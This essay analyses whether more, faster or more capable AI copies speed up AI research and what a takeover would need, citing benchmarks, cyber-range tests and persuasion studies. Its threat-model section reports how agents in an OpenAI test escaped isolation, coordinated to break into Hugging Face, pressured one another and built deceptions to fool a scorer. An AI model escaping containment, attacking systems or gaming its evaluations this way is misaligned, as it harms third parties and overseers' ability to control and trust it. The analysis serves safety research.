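| Their quality | median at a leading AI company | a normal mix, after rapid hiring | level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with the same chips as NormalCorp. It runs 200,000 AI researchers at 50 times human speed for one calendar year. Each researcher gets 50 years of working time, but the company has only one year of compute to spread across that time.

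SlowCorp would presumably achieve much less than NormalCorp. Greenblatt, who wrote most of the post, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's total progress. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar or larger, so he expects it to speed up progress at least tenfold, and most likely about 20-fold.

The argument is aimed at people who think slower researchers would cripple a company but faster ones would hardly help it. They need to explain why extra speed stops being useful at roughly human speed. Greenblatt and Lifland imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people but have similar computers. If the aliens assumed their own speed was close to the useful maximum, they would wrongly conclude that researchers as fast as humans would add little.

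The companies differ in the number, quality and speed of their researchers, but speed contributes most to the estimated gain. To allow for crowding, Greenblatt and Lifland count the 50-fold increase in staff as only about a threefold gain, which corresponds to a parallel exponent of 0.3. They don't discount the 50-fold increase in speed this way. That increase includes a factor of three for working around the clock and something for better coordination, so the copies would think at most about 17 times as fast as people. Even with more, better and faster researchers, the estimated gain is only 20-fold, less than half the increase in speed.

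One objection is that companies already balance their spending on staff and chips, so slowing researchers down could do far more harm than speeding them up would do good. In the same way, a wheat farmer with a hundredth of the usual water would lose most of the crop, but a hundred times the usual amount would add little to it. Greenblatt replies that the compute used in AI research has grown more than ten-millionfold since 2012, so useful research evidently doesn't depend on a narrow range of ratios between researchers and compute.

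That growth took years, however, and researchers changed their methods as it happened. A commenter on the post noted that SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips per researcher and no established way to use them. It would probably flounder if it were dropped into today's industry. If the world had always had so few researchers and so many chips, SlowCorp would have automated much of its routine work long before, and the commenter couldn't guess how well it would do. This weakens the intuition that the argument starts from, but it weakens the conclusion less because, as the commenter accepted, AutomatedCorp would have plenty of thinking time to adapt its own methods.

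Other readers objected that some experiments can't be rushed. Ten times as many chips generally won't finish a training run ten times sooner, because moving data between them takes time. SlowCorp might fail for this reason alone, in which case its failure wouldn't be evidence about the value of fast researchers. To avoid this problem, Greenblatt asks readers to imagine that SlowCorp's chips are 50 times faster instead of 50 times more numerous. That makes the comparison fair, but it also removes from the thought experiment one of the main things that could hold AutomatedCorp back.

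A harder objection, raised in the discussion under *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, is that progress may depend on the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs. That number hasn't grown along with compute, because the largest runs have grown too. Greenblatt answered that lessons from smaller experiments usually carry over to larger ones, and that if they don't, AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller model. He estimated that training with a thousandth of the compute would set it back by a little over four years of progress in algorithms, which a 20-fold speedup would soon make up. The objector agreed that this was plausible, but asked whether anyone could have invented reasoning models through experiments on models the size of GPT-2, from 2019. Such models may be too weak for the experiments to show anything.

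### When half the time is waiting

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports that AI researchers who spoke to the research organisation expected several things to hold them back even with AI help, including the compute for large experiments, the time experiments take to run and the collection of real-world data. Small experiments, by contrast, mostly require people's time to write the code. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* adds that training each new generation of models could take months. If it takes three months, a company can train at most four generations a year in sequence, however fast its researchers think.

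Suppose a project takes a person 100 days, half spent thinking and half spent waiting for tests, deliveries and replies. Faster thinking shortens only the thinking time.

| Thinking speed | Days of thinking | Days of waiting | Total days | Project speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 50 | 50 | 100 | 1 |
| 2 times | 25 | 50 | 75 | 1.3 |
| 10 times | 5 | 50 | 55 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 0.5 | 50 | 50.5 | 1.98 |
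| 1,000 times | 0.05 | 50 | 50.05 | 2.0 |

This is an example of Amdahl's law, where waiting is the part that doesn't speed up. The first tenfold increase in thinking speed provides most of the gain, and the next tenfold increase saves only four and a half days.

Even a little waiting matters at high speeds. If researchers think 50 times faster but 3 percent of their original time was unavoidable waiting, their work goes about 20 times faster. If half of their time was waiting, it goes less than twice as fast. Greenblatt's 20-fold guess also counts the gains from more and better researchers, so its match with the 3 percent case is partly a coincidence. But a speedup of that size is possible only if AI research involves very little unavoidable waiting, or if abundant thinking can remove most of it.

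More thinking can remove some of the time spent waiting for tests. Say a 100-day project consists of ten rounds, each with five days of planning and a five-day test. At a hundred times human speed, the planning for each round takes a little over an hour. During each test, the copy can do as much thinking as a person does in 500 days. If it uses that time to design more informative tests and needs only six rounds, the project takes about 30 days. If the ten original tests don't depend on one another and there is enough equipment to run them all at once, the waiting falls to five days.

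A fast copy can also work on other projects while it waits for test results. Suppose there are a hundred of these ten-round projects, each with its own test equipment. A hundred ordinary copies would finish them in 100 days. One copy at a hundred times the speed could plan and start the first project's test, move on to the next project, and return to the first when its result was ready. If switching between projects took no time, it would finish all hundred in about 55 days. So one fast copy can still replace a hundred ordinary ones when half of an ordinary copy's time on each project is spent waiting.

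Some jobs involve much more waiting than others. A copy looking for errors in a program on its own computer hardly waits at all, while a copy negotiating with a person has to wait for each answer. If the copy thinks a hundred times faster than a human, it can do about 17 hours' worth of human thinking during a ten-minute wait. That may make its next message much better, but it doesn't make the person reply any sooner.

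### A cap from fixed compute

Chips limit how many experiments a company can run as well as how soon each one finishes. Some economists argue that if the supply of chips is fixed, this puts a ceiling on the pace of AI research. They use a standard formula for combining two inputs:

pace = [0.5 × compute^ρ + 0.5 × labour^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Compute, labour and pace are all set to 1 at today's levels. Labour means all the thinking that goes into research, whether it comes from more researchers, faster ones or better ones. The parameter ρ (rho, unrelated to the correlation between copies' errors) measures how easily labour can replace compute. If ρ is zero, the pace is the square root of the product of compute and labour, and more labour can raise it without limit. If ρ is negative, the pace can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ), however much labour there is.

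| Increase in labour, compute fixed | Pace if ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 10 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| 10,000-fold | 100 | 15 | 5.3 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 1,000 | 24 | 5.6 |
| Unlimited | no ceiling | 32 | 5.7 |

If ρ is −0.4, even unlimited numbers of researchers who thought infinitely fast would make progress only about six times as fast as today. If ρ is −0.2, the limit is about 30 times. Epoch AI used −0.4 when it argued that AI research could not keep accelerating for long on fixed hardware. That value is based on a study of American manufacturing by Oberfield and Raval (2014), and Epoch AI acknowledged that it knew of no good estimate for AI research itself. Published estimates for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the limit between about 2 and 100 times today's pace.

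Tom Davidson replies to this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The economic studies usually cover cases in which the ratio of labour to capital changes by a factor of about two, but the forecast applies their results to factors of thousands or millions. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers cleverer or faster at thinking. Studies over longer periods find values of ρ closer to zero, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise to use whatever is abundant. That takes people years, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might do it in days or weeks. If he is right, fast researchers would raise the ceiling much sooner than larger numbers of slow ones could.

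He also argues that experiments are the scarce input, and that compute matters only because experiments require it. If better algorithms halve the compute needed to train a model of given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on such models. Researchers could also stop unpromising experiments early, learn more from small ones, or look for improvements that need few experiments. A washing-machine factory has few comparable options. He therefore finds a ceiling below tenfold implausible, and thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0.

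Much of this is judgement, as Davidson says, and a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. His answer on experiments near the size of the largest training runs is also incomplete. He points out that over the past ten years the largest runs have grown faster than the supply of chips, so the world could run fewer of these experiments, yet algorithms kept improving. But the supply of chips was still growing very quickly, so researchers had more and more compute for everything else. The past ten years therefore don't show what would happen if the supply stopped growing.

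For the values of ρ Davidson considers likely, the ceiling makes little difference at first. A hundredfold increase in labour speeds up research sixfold if ρ is −0.2 and tenfold if ρ is zero. The gap becomes very large only after labour grows about 100,000-fold. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that, despite this bottleneck, software improvements alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year.

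## What greater capability per copy adds, and whether numbers can replace it

The labour term in that formula measures better researchers and extra researchers in the same unit, which implies that a large enough workforce can always match a more capable one. That is unrealistic when a job includes a step that ordinary copies have almost no chance of finding.

### A genius counted in ordinary researchers

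Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* forecasts how far AI could improve on a fixed stock of chips once AI systems do all the research. Its model converts gains in ability into extra researchers working in parallel. A reader questioned this step in the online discussion, arguing that we can learn almost nothing about researchers with superhuman abilities from data on how AI progress responded to more human researchers. A few months into such an explosion, the best AI might make advances in a month that people working in parallel could hardly match in the same time, however many there were. An enormous number of people might still make those advances, but by something closer to blind search than to thinking.

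The reader gave two reasons for taking this seriously. First, historians of science disagree about how much progress comes from a few outstanding people, and the answer probably varies by field. Second, machine learning currently depends less on deep understanding than other hard sciences do, but that could change once researchers are superhuman, and the ability of the best researcher might then determine how fast the field advances. The reader also imagined a person who had memorised and understood the whole internet, and who might easily see ideas that everybody else had missed. Each new AI that became the most capable thinker in the world might likewise find new ideas that were easy for it, so the diminishing returns that human researchers have met would be a poor guide to its progress.

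One of the paper's authors agreed with much of this. He expected most of the progress to come from greater ability, partly because a developer would already have so many copies that more would add little. He also accepted that no number of average researchers might match one genius. But his method starts by comparing average researchers with only slightly better ones.

As an illustration, he supposed that researchers one standard deviation above average (a standard measure of how widely a group is spread) make progress 1.5 times as fast, and that tripling the number of average researchers would do the same. He then assumed that every further standard deviation multiplies the pace by 1.5 again. After s steps,

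pace = 1.5^s, and equivalent number of researchers = 3^s

| Standard deviations above average | Pace of progress | Counts as this many times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 9 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 81 |
| 5.7 | 10 | about 500 |
| 8 | 26 | about 6,600 |

The rule that tripling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.5 times as fast implies a parallel exponent of 0.37, because 3^0.37 is about 1.5. A genius who speeds up progress tenfold therefore has the same effect as multiplying the number of researchers by about 500.

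The figure of 500 is much less certain than the tenfold pace. If one standard deviation of ability had the same effect as doubling the number of researchers, the genius would count as only about 50 times as many researchers. If it had the same effect as multiplying the number by five, the genius would count as about 9,300 times as many. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* says that its authors know of no good evidence for the exponent.

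The author also said that the model makes two unrealistic assumptions, which he hoped would roughly cancel out. It converts ability into extra researchers, and it lets extra researchers keep helping without limit. If those researchers are real, Trammell's ceiling on parallel work contradicts the second assumption. If a project can use only a hundred times its present staff, no amount of hiring will make it ten times as fast. This does not undermine the forecast as long as greater ability keeps helping, because most of the model's "researchers" represent ability. But the 500 does not mean that 500 average people could replace the genius.

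### Whether every step is worth the same

Researchers can check the value of each step only where there are people to compare. If ability followed a bell curve, a field of 30,000 researchers would contain about one person four standard deviations above the average. At that point the pace has risen about fivefold, and the rest of the increase to tenfold is extrapolated.

Suppose each of the first three standard deviations above average multiplies the pace of research by 1.5. If each of the next three multiplies it by 1.2, someone six standard deviations above average raises the pace 5.8-fold, as much as having about 120 times as many researchers would. If each of the next three multiplies it by 2, the same person raises the pace 27-fold, equivalent to about 7,600 times as many researchers. With 1.5 throughout, the equivalent would be about 730 times as many. Changing the multiplier for the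 upper three steps from 1.2 to 2 therefore raises the equivalent number of researchers by a factor of more than 60, and those steps are the hardest to measure.

The author guessed that the steps get bigger near the top. The best person in a field can reach some ideas that no one else can, while the tenth best has nine rivals for any idea within their reach. A survey could test this by asking how much faster a company staffed with copies of the best researcher would work than one staffed with copies of the tenth best. The survey he relied on compared median researchers with top ones, so it could not detect differences among those at the top. Fixed delays have the opposite effect. If experiments take the same time whoever designs them, each further gain in ability has less time left to save, though more capable researchers may also need fewer experiments.

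Ability measured by rank follows a different pattern. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Greenblatt speculates that developers could turn each tenfold increase in effective compute into three times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed and a 20-fold improvement in rank among human professionals. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra training compute. Moving from the 1,000th best software engineer to the 100th best would be a tenfold improvement in rank. He thinks the gain in rank is about the same wherever a system starts, at least within roughly the top quarter of people.

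On a bell curve, successive 20-fold improvements in rank are smaller and smaller steps in ability. Going from the top 25 percent to the top 1.25 percent takes about 1.6 standard deviations, but the next two 20-fold improvements take about 1.0 and 0.8. So if each standard deviation is worth the same, each tenfold increase in compute adds less than the one before. The two rules can both hold only if exceptional ability is more common than a bell curve predicts. Rank also stops being useful once a system is better than every person.

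### What a larger training run buys

The author's forecast assumed that a tenfold increase in effective training compute makes research four times as fast. In response to the reader's question, he made a second estimate of this speedup and got 2.2 times. He based it on a survey of AI company researchers, conducted for AI 2027, and on Greenblatt's estimate of how much compute separates a weaker human expert from a better one.

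His first answer had been only 1.5, but another reader noticed that he had taken the wrong figure from the survey. He had used the 2.5-fold gain from replacing a company's actual staff with top researchers, but an actual staff already includes some top researchers. His model assumes that every copy improves at once, so the right figure is the 6.25-fold gain from replacing a staff made up entirely of median researchers. Since 6.25 is 2.5 squared, the correction roughly squared his answer too.

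The gap between the two remaining estimates compounds with each tenfold increase in effective compute. After five such increases, research would be about 1,000 times as fast on the first estimate and about 50 times as fast on the second. The second estimate may be too low, because Greenblatt assumed that developers would use part of each increase to run more copies and run them faster.

They also differ on whether greater ability adds more than greater numbers. With the exponent of 0.37 from the illustration, a fourfold gain in pace is equivalent to having about 43 times as many researchers, and a 2.2-fold gain to about 8.5 times as many. Compared with running ten times as many copies, greater ability therefore adds much more on the higher estimate and slightly less on the lower one. The author noticed that his second calculation pointed to a result like this and thought it seemed wrong.

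Another critic objected that the paper's model was far more detailed than knowledge of its inputs justified, and that half the inputs to one of its estimates were guesses by five employees of AI companies. The author answered that the model is only four lines of code, and that the paper is long because it tries to estimate the inputs carefully. The paper calls the result a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The exchange is most useful for showing what must be assumed to convert ability into an equivalent number of copies.

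### Chimpanzees and people

The largest familiar gap in ability between minds is between chimpanzees and humans. No group of chimpanzees, however large, would build a telescope, but neither would one person who grew up without books, tools or teachers. *New report*, an outline of Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, raises the problem of how much of the gap comes from humans being individually smarter and how much from their ability to accumulate knowledge across generations, which may have given them a one-time gain.

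In the second explanation, numbers matter a lot, because many people contributed to what each person now knows. But numbers only had this effect once individuals could learn complicated ideas and teach them. Large populations of less capable animals did not produce the same result, even with more time. AI models already learn from centuries of human writing, so a more capable AI would not get that gain again. The comparison shows that the usefulness of numbers can depend on individuals passing a threshold in ability, but it does not show whether there is another threshold or where it would be.

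### One champion against 50,000 players

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a single game over the internet against anyone who wanted to join the other side. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. They chose each move by vote, with a day to decide. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and later said he had never put as much effort into any other game.

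Most of Kasparov's opponents would have lost quickly on their own, so the group played far above the level of its typical member, but it still lost. The result suggests a limit on what numbers can do but doesn't establish one, because the game was unusual in several ways. Four strong young players advised the voters, and one of them, the 15-year-old Irina Krush, organised much of the analysis. Many participants used chess programs. The group discussed its plans on a public forum that Kasparov read. Voting could also favour a popular move over the best one.

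Some of these features helped the crowd and others hurt it. Because a few analysts did much of the important work, another 50,000 voters might have added very little. A cleaner experiment would use many games, private discussion and players of the same known strength, and would vary the size of the team to see whether its results ever matched the champion's.

Game-playing programs allow a more exact comparison. In the 2021 paper *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Andy Jones trained programs of different strengths to play Hex, in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board of hexagons. The programs played better when they did more searching ahead before each move. Each tenfold increase in training compute let a program play equally well with about one fifteenth of the search. At that rate, a program with a thousandth of the training compute would need about 3,400 times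 the search to play as well.

In Hex, a weaker system can match a stronger one if it has enough compute to search during play. But Jones gave the extra compute to a single player, whose search could build on what it had already found. He did not test many weak players against a strong one, and his boards were small, with at most nine cells on a side. Hex also has fixed rules, so a program can work out exactly what position each move leads to and tell for certain who has won. Scientific research rarely offers either advantage.

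### Sixty-eight open problems

Mathematics provides a harder comparison with current models. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) introduced a set of 68 conjectures, all open in August 2026 and most posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, chose the ones he considered most difficult and interesting. A model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt.

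A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra disproved problem 74, about colouring infinite graphs, for $218, and proved problem 126, about the prime factors of sums, for $247.

Luck is a poor explanation for Astra scoring two and Sol scoring zero. The scores alone leave room for it, because if Sol averaged two, it would still score zero about one time in seven. But counting later attempts, Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four, each time for less than $300. A model with the same ability would very probably have solved at least one of them in the benchmark.

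It is unclear from the benchmark how many attempts a weaker model would need, because the other four models made only eight attempts between them on the two problems. If each attempt had a 25 percent chance of success, all eight would fail about 10 percent of the time. Astra's solutions to problem 74 cost between $47 and $271. If Sol had a 1 percent chance of solving it on each attempt, the 230 attempts needed for a 90 percent chance of success would cost up to $69,000. If Sol's chance were one in a million, the attempts needed would cost about $690 million.

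Making many attempts should work well here, because Lean rejects nearly all false proofs and one success is enough. Epoch AI gave Astra, but not the weaker models, further attempts, some with larger budgets, and Astra solved three more problems. It solved one in two of four attempts and the other two in one of three attempts each. With a one-in-three chance per attempt, six attempts give about a 91 percent chance of success, so extra copies of the strongest model were useful on problems it could solve only some of the time.

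Most of the problems were harder. Adamczewski and Bloom report 172 attempts on 56 other conjectures, about three each, without a solution. If Astra had had a one-in-three chance of success on each attempt, it would have solved about 39 of them. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, which would have paid for over 700 attempts by Sol. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) suggests that future work measure how the number of solutions grows with the budget and the number of attempts. Running that test on a weaker model as well would show how many extra attempts make up for lower ability.

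Astra's copies sometimes found different proofs of the same result. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom thought that the six disproofs of problem 74 contained three distinct arguments and that the four proofs of problem 126 also contained three. Copies of one model can evidently take different approaches, so repeated attempts are more useful than they would be if every copy took the same one.

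Some of the gap between models may come from differences in their ability to write formal proofs, rather than to find ideas. An OpenAI model's earlier solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on. So a weaker model might have the right idea but run out of money before finishing the formal proof. Models could also delegate work to subagents during each attempt, so the benchmark did not strictly compare single copies. But $300 could not pay for a very large team, and Epoch AI did not vary the number of subagents.

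By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many came from OpenAI's release that month of more than 700 proofs. Some method could evidently solve several problems that Astra had failed to solve in its first few attempts. The number of solutions alone is not enough to tell whether a better model, more attempts or human help made them possible.

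A weaker model may also look incapable because nobody has asked it the right question. In August OpenAI announced Astra's solutions to ten open mathematics problems. Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes a comment by Ryan Fedasiuk that two older models, Sol and Fable, had since proved one of the same results, the existence of non-sofic groups, in their ordinary chat interfaces. By then people knew that AI could solve the problem, and if the older models could search the web, they might have found parts of the answer there. Still, the fact that Astra solved it first did not show that the weaker models had no chance of doing so.

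More attempts can also help by covering more problems. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project that ran a proof-searching agent over 353 statements of Erdős problems and their variants, and resolved nine. Many of the Erdős problems that AI solved early on were obscure and needed only small changes to known methods. A large population of moderately capable copies could solve many obscure problems like these without making progress on a famous one.

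All of these tests begin with a question someone else wrote. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that in much of mathematics, finding the right question is the harder part. More copies would probably be a worse substitute for ability in finding questions, because a computer can check a proof but cannot reliably pick the most fruitful of a million suggested questions.

### A network takeover in 32 steps

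On long tasks, a modest difference in ability can produce a large difference in results. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated attack against a company's network, with 32 steps from the first reconnaissance to full control. It estimates that a person would need 20 hours. In results from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16, as The Decoder reported.

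Mythos Preview's average was less than 40 percent higher, but only Mythos Preview reached the end. A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose a copy has the same chance of completing every step, and one failure ends the attempt. The table gives the number of separate attempts that each of two imaginary copies would need for a 90 percent chance of finishing at least once.

| Chance at each step | Finishes 32 steps | Attempts needed | Finishes 100 steps | Attempts needed |
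|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 27% | 8 | 1.7% | about 135 |
| 90% | 3.4% | 66 | 0.003% | about 87,000 |

Matching the stronger copies takes about eight times as many weaker copies on the 32-step job and about 640 times as many on a 100-step job. The number of weaker copies needed to replace one stronger copy therefore depends on the length of the job as well as on the two models.

The real failures were probably not spread this evenly across the steps. Under the simple model, a copy that averaged 16 steps would finish about one attempt in five, yet Opus 4.6 had not finished any. It may have kept getting stuck at the same difficult steps. In that case, extra attempts help much less, and they don't help at all if Opus 4.6 has no chance of getting past one of those steps.

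Extra copies could be far more useful if they worked as a team. If each new copy could start from the furthest point an earlier one had reached, no copy would have to complete the whole chain in one run. With a 90 percent chance of success at each step, a 100-step job would then take an average of about 111 tries at single steps, instead of tens of thousands of attempts at the whole job. This works only if the copies can tell which progress is real and if a failed try does not undo it. AISI's figures come from separate attempts, so they don't measure how far a team of Opus 4.6 copies would get by sharing progress.

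In a later round, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the network in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished the first network in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement from three successes to six with confidence, but the Cooling Tower result suggests that the newer version was more capable.

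AISI also compares how many steps each model completes at different levels of token use. This comes closer than a single score to showing how many weaker copies could match a more capable one, but it measures the effect of giving one copy more tokens, not of adding copies. A copy with more tokens can use what it has already learned about the network, which a new copy doesn't know unless another copy passes it on.

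### The price of a more capable copy

A fair comparison of capability and numbers would give both models the same chips, which would usually mean running fewer copies of the more capable one. Astra's price per token is about twice Sol's, so Epoch AI's $300 limit bought roughly twice as many tokens for Sol as for Astra. If the prices reflect computing costs, a developer could run about two copies of Sol for each copy of Astra. Two copies of Sol would probably translate more routine documents than one copy of Astra. But for problem 74, the single copy of Astra is the better choice unless Sol's chance of success is much higher than its one failure suggests.

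The handicap was smaller in practice, because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices and Epoch AI calculated its costs at Sol's lower prices. Attempts that reached the $300 limit by that calculation had actually cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by counting only solutions that cost $300 or less at Astra's true prices, which excluded a disproof that cost $405. Astra's lead in the benchmark therefore did not come from the extra money, although the agent had planned its work around a budget larger than $300.

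The price difference tends to shrink because the cost of reaching a given level of ability has been falling quickly. Developers can use each efficiency gain to offer the same ability more cheaply or to build something more capable. Forethought notes that companies do both, and gives GPT-3.5 Turbo, a cheaper version of an existing model, as an example of the first. Over the past decade, however, most of the growth in AI's economic importance came from new abilities rather than from doing old tasks with less computing power.

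That history is indirect evidence about whether more copies can replace greater capability. GPT-2 mostly produced incoherent text, and a company today could run an enormous number of copies of it for very little money. Customers pay far more for a few copies of a recent model, because nobody has found a way to organise any number of GPT-2s into a competent programmer. Extra copies may make up for a smaller difference in capability more easily. The models in the Erdős and network tests are much closer in capability than GPT-2 and its successors, but without a trial of large teams, nobody knows how many copies of the weaker models it would take to match the stronger ones.

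## Which of the three a takeover would need

An AI system that tried to take control from people might have to invent a decisive technology, break into computer systems, win people over, run an economy and armed forces, and survive attempts to shut it down. How well number, speed and capability can substitute for one another depends on the task. People who disagree about how many copies a takeover would need are often imagining different mixes of these tasks.

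### Four positions

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky contrasts his argument from numbers with an older one from Bostrom, who imagines a system with "cognitive superpowers". It does its own AI research, breaks into software across the world, manipulates people and quickly makes a fortune. It also designs cheap weapons that can defeat armies, and it plans well enough to avoid attempts that people might detect and stop. Karnofsky agrees that such a system would be dangerous but thinks AI could be dangerous without those powers. He imagines a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation through the internet. People on Earth would have good reason to worry even if nobody on that planet was cleverer than the people here.

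Eliezer Yudkowsky considers ability even more important. He has long argued that one system far more capable than people could invent technology they would not understand in time to resist, and would use it without warning. On this view, the initial number of copies hardly matters, because the system could make more whenever it needed them.

Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, guessed in 2023, with about 75 percent confidence, that a single high-end gaming PC could run a human-level system at human speed once programmers had made the software efficient. The graphics chip in such a PC performs on the order of 10^14 operations a second, which is also the rate Karnofsky assumes for one copy. Byrnes worries that a dangerous system might not need a data centre. Nobody has written such efficient software, and today's large models fall far short of it. The weights of Kimi K2.6 alone would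 fill the memory of about 20 of those graphics chips.

Sceptics reply that number, speed and capability are different from power. In the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish an AI's intelligence from its power to change its environment, and they think people can keep limiting that power. People control factories, mines, weapons and public offices, and an AI that thinks better or faster still has to gain control of them.

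The strength of this objection depends on how much equipment people let AI control. Karnofsky expects companies and governments to put AI in charge of robots, vehicles and drones because it will be profitable or useful. Copies that already operated the equipment would not have to seize it. If people were more cautious, an AI would have to get nearly all its physical power through theft, purchase or persuasion.

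### Inventing a decisive technology

Capability matters most when an invention depends on an idea that ordinary specialists are very unlikely to have. If their chance of having it is not too small, and a reliable test can identify it, ordinary copies can make up for their lower ability by trying many times.

Designing a weapon is only part of making one, though. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and more than 90 percent of its budget went on building factories and producing the nuclear material. A hundred times as many physicists, or physicists who thought a hundred times faster, would still have needed the factories.

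In Bostrom's scenario, the system avoids this problem by finding weapons it can build quickly and cheaply. Greater capability would then replace factories and workers as well as other researchers. The most important disagreement between Yudkowsky and the sceptics is probably whether such a shortcut exists. Evidence about AI can't settle this, because the answer depends partly on physics and biology. If there is no shortcut, even a brilliant system would need years of industrial work, and people would have time to notice.

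A technology is also decisive only until others can copy or counter it. Speed helps even if it doesn't improve the invention itself, because a faster group can use its discovery before its rivals catch up. This advantage shrinks when construction and testing take most of the time.

### Breaking into computer systems

Large numbers of copies are better suited to breaking into computer systems than to most of the other work a takeover would need. Each attempt takes few resources, the copies rarely have to wait for anything physical, and they can usually tell at once whether they have succeeded. More capable copies still have an advantage in long intrusions, as AISI found using a simulated network, because an attacker has to get through every stage.

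An incident in July 2026 provides the best evidence so far on what having many copies can add. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a piece of software through one particular flaw. The company meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared software store. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

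METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened from the messages and about 1,300 records of individual agents. Roughly 95 percent of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and the others were apparently copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they were looking for ways to get a passing score anyway. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the automatic scoring worked, and they were not attempting a takeover.

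The agents' numbers helped them use each discovery quickly. On the morning of 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face passwords exposed on the internet and posted them for the others. Early the next day, the same agent found a way to read files on one of the company's servers. Another agent repeated the trick and shared it, and hundreds abandoned other projects to join in. That afternoon, about 30 hours after the first agent posted the passwords, a third agent ran its own code on the servers. The agents then divided the work and spread through much more of the company's systems overnight.

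The group could also run experiments that were impossible for a single agent. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it could never watch the scoring. Some agents that were about to finish left behind small programs that reported to the others what happened next. Others agreed to tests that would probably ruin their own chances, sometimes after heavy pressure from agents acting as recruiters. METR thinks that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached some of the group's milestones by itself. Extra speed would not replace numbers in these experiments, because a faster copy's run would still end before the scoring.

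Individual agents made the breakthroughs, and one agent made the first two. A larger group was more likely to include an agent that tried the right thing. But nearly all the agents were copies of one model, so the group had few abilities that a typical member lacked.

The agents' errors were also correlated, so having many agents did not correct a mistake they shared. Within hours of starting the message board, they had worked out how to calculate the correct answer to any of their tasks. They didn't submit these answers because a paper about ExploitGym had led them to expect that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI ran no such check, so the calculated answers would have passed, but hundreds of agents spent days on elaborate deceptions to get past one.

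Coordination was uneven too. Agents invented a system of holds and vetoes to protect shared equipment, but one gave the others only about 40 seconds to object before it took a risky step. Others overwrote work that another agent had asked them to leave alone. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 began publishing keys for signing their messages. By 13 July, the end of the period METR studied, the group had still not found a general way to fool the scorer.

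Nobody has rerun the episode with 50 agents, or with a few that are more capable, so it is unclear how many of the 700 the attack needed. The investigators found it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. The order of events suggests that a handful of able agents made the attack possible, and that the large group then carried it much further than the handful could have in the same time.

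### Persuading and recruiting people

An AI without hands or legal standing would probably need human help, and each person can follow only one conversation at a time. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in studies for the University of Oxford and AISI. In the first two experiments, people rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, discussed the policy in writing with an AI or a human, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who researched the issues beforehand and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

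| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds to reply | Change in opinion, compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 points less |
| The same debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 points less |
| AI held to human length and pace | 55 | 92 | 4.2 points less |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

Unrestricted AI changed opinions by about 14 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length at a human pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its advantage seems to come from how much it can say. It made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, compared with about 12 when restricted. The number of claims predicted its success better than the number of accurate claims did.

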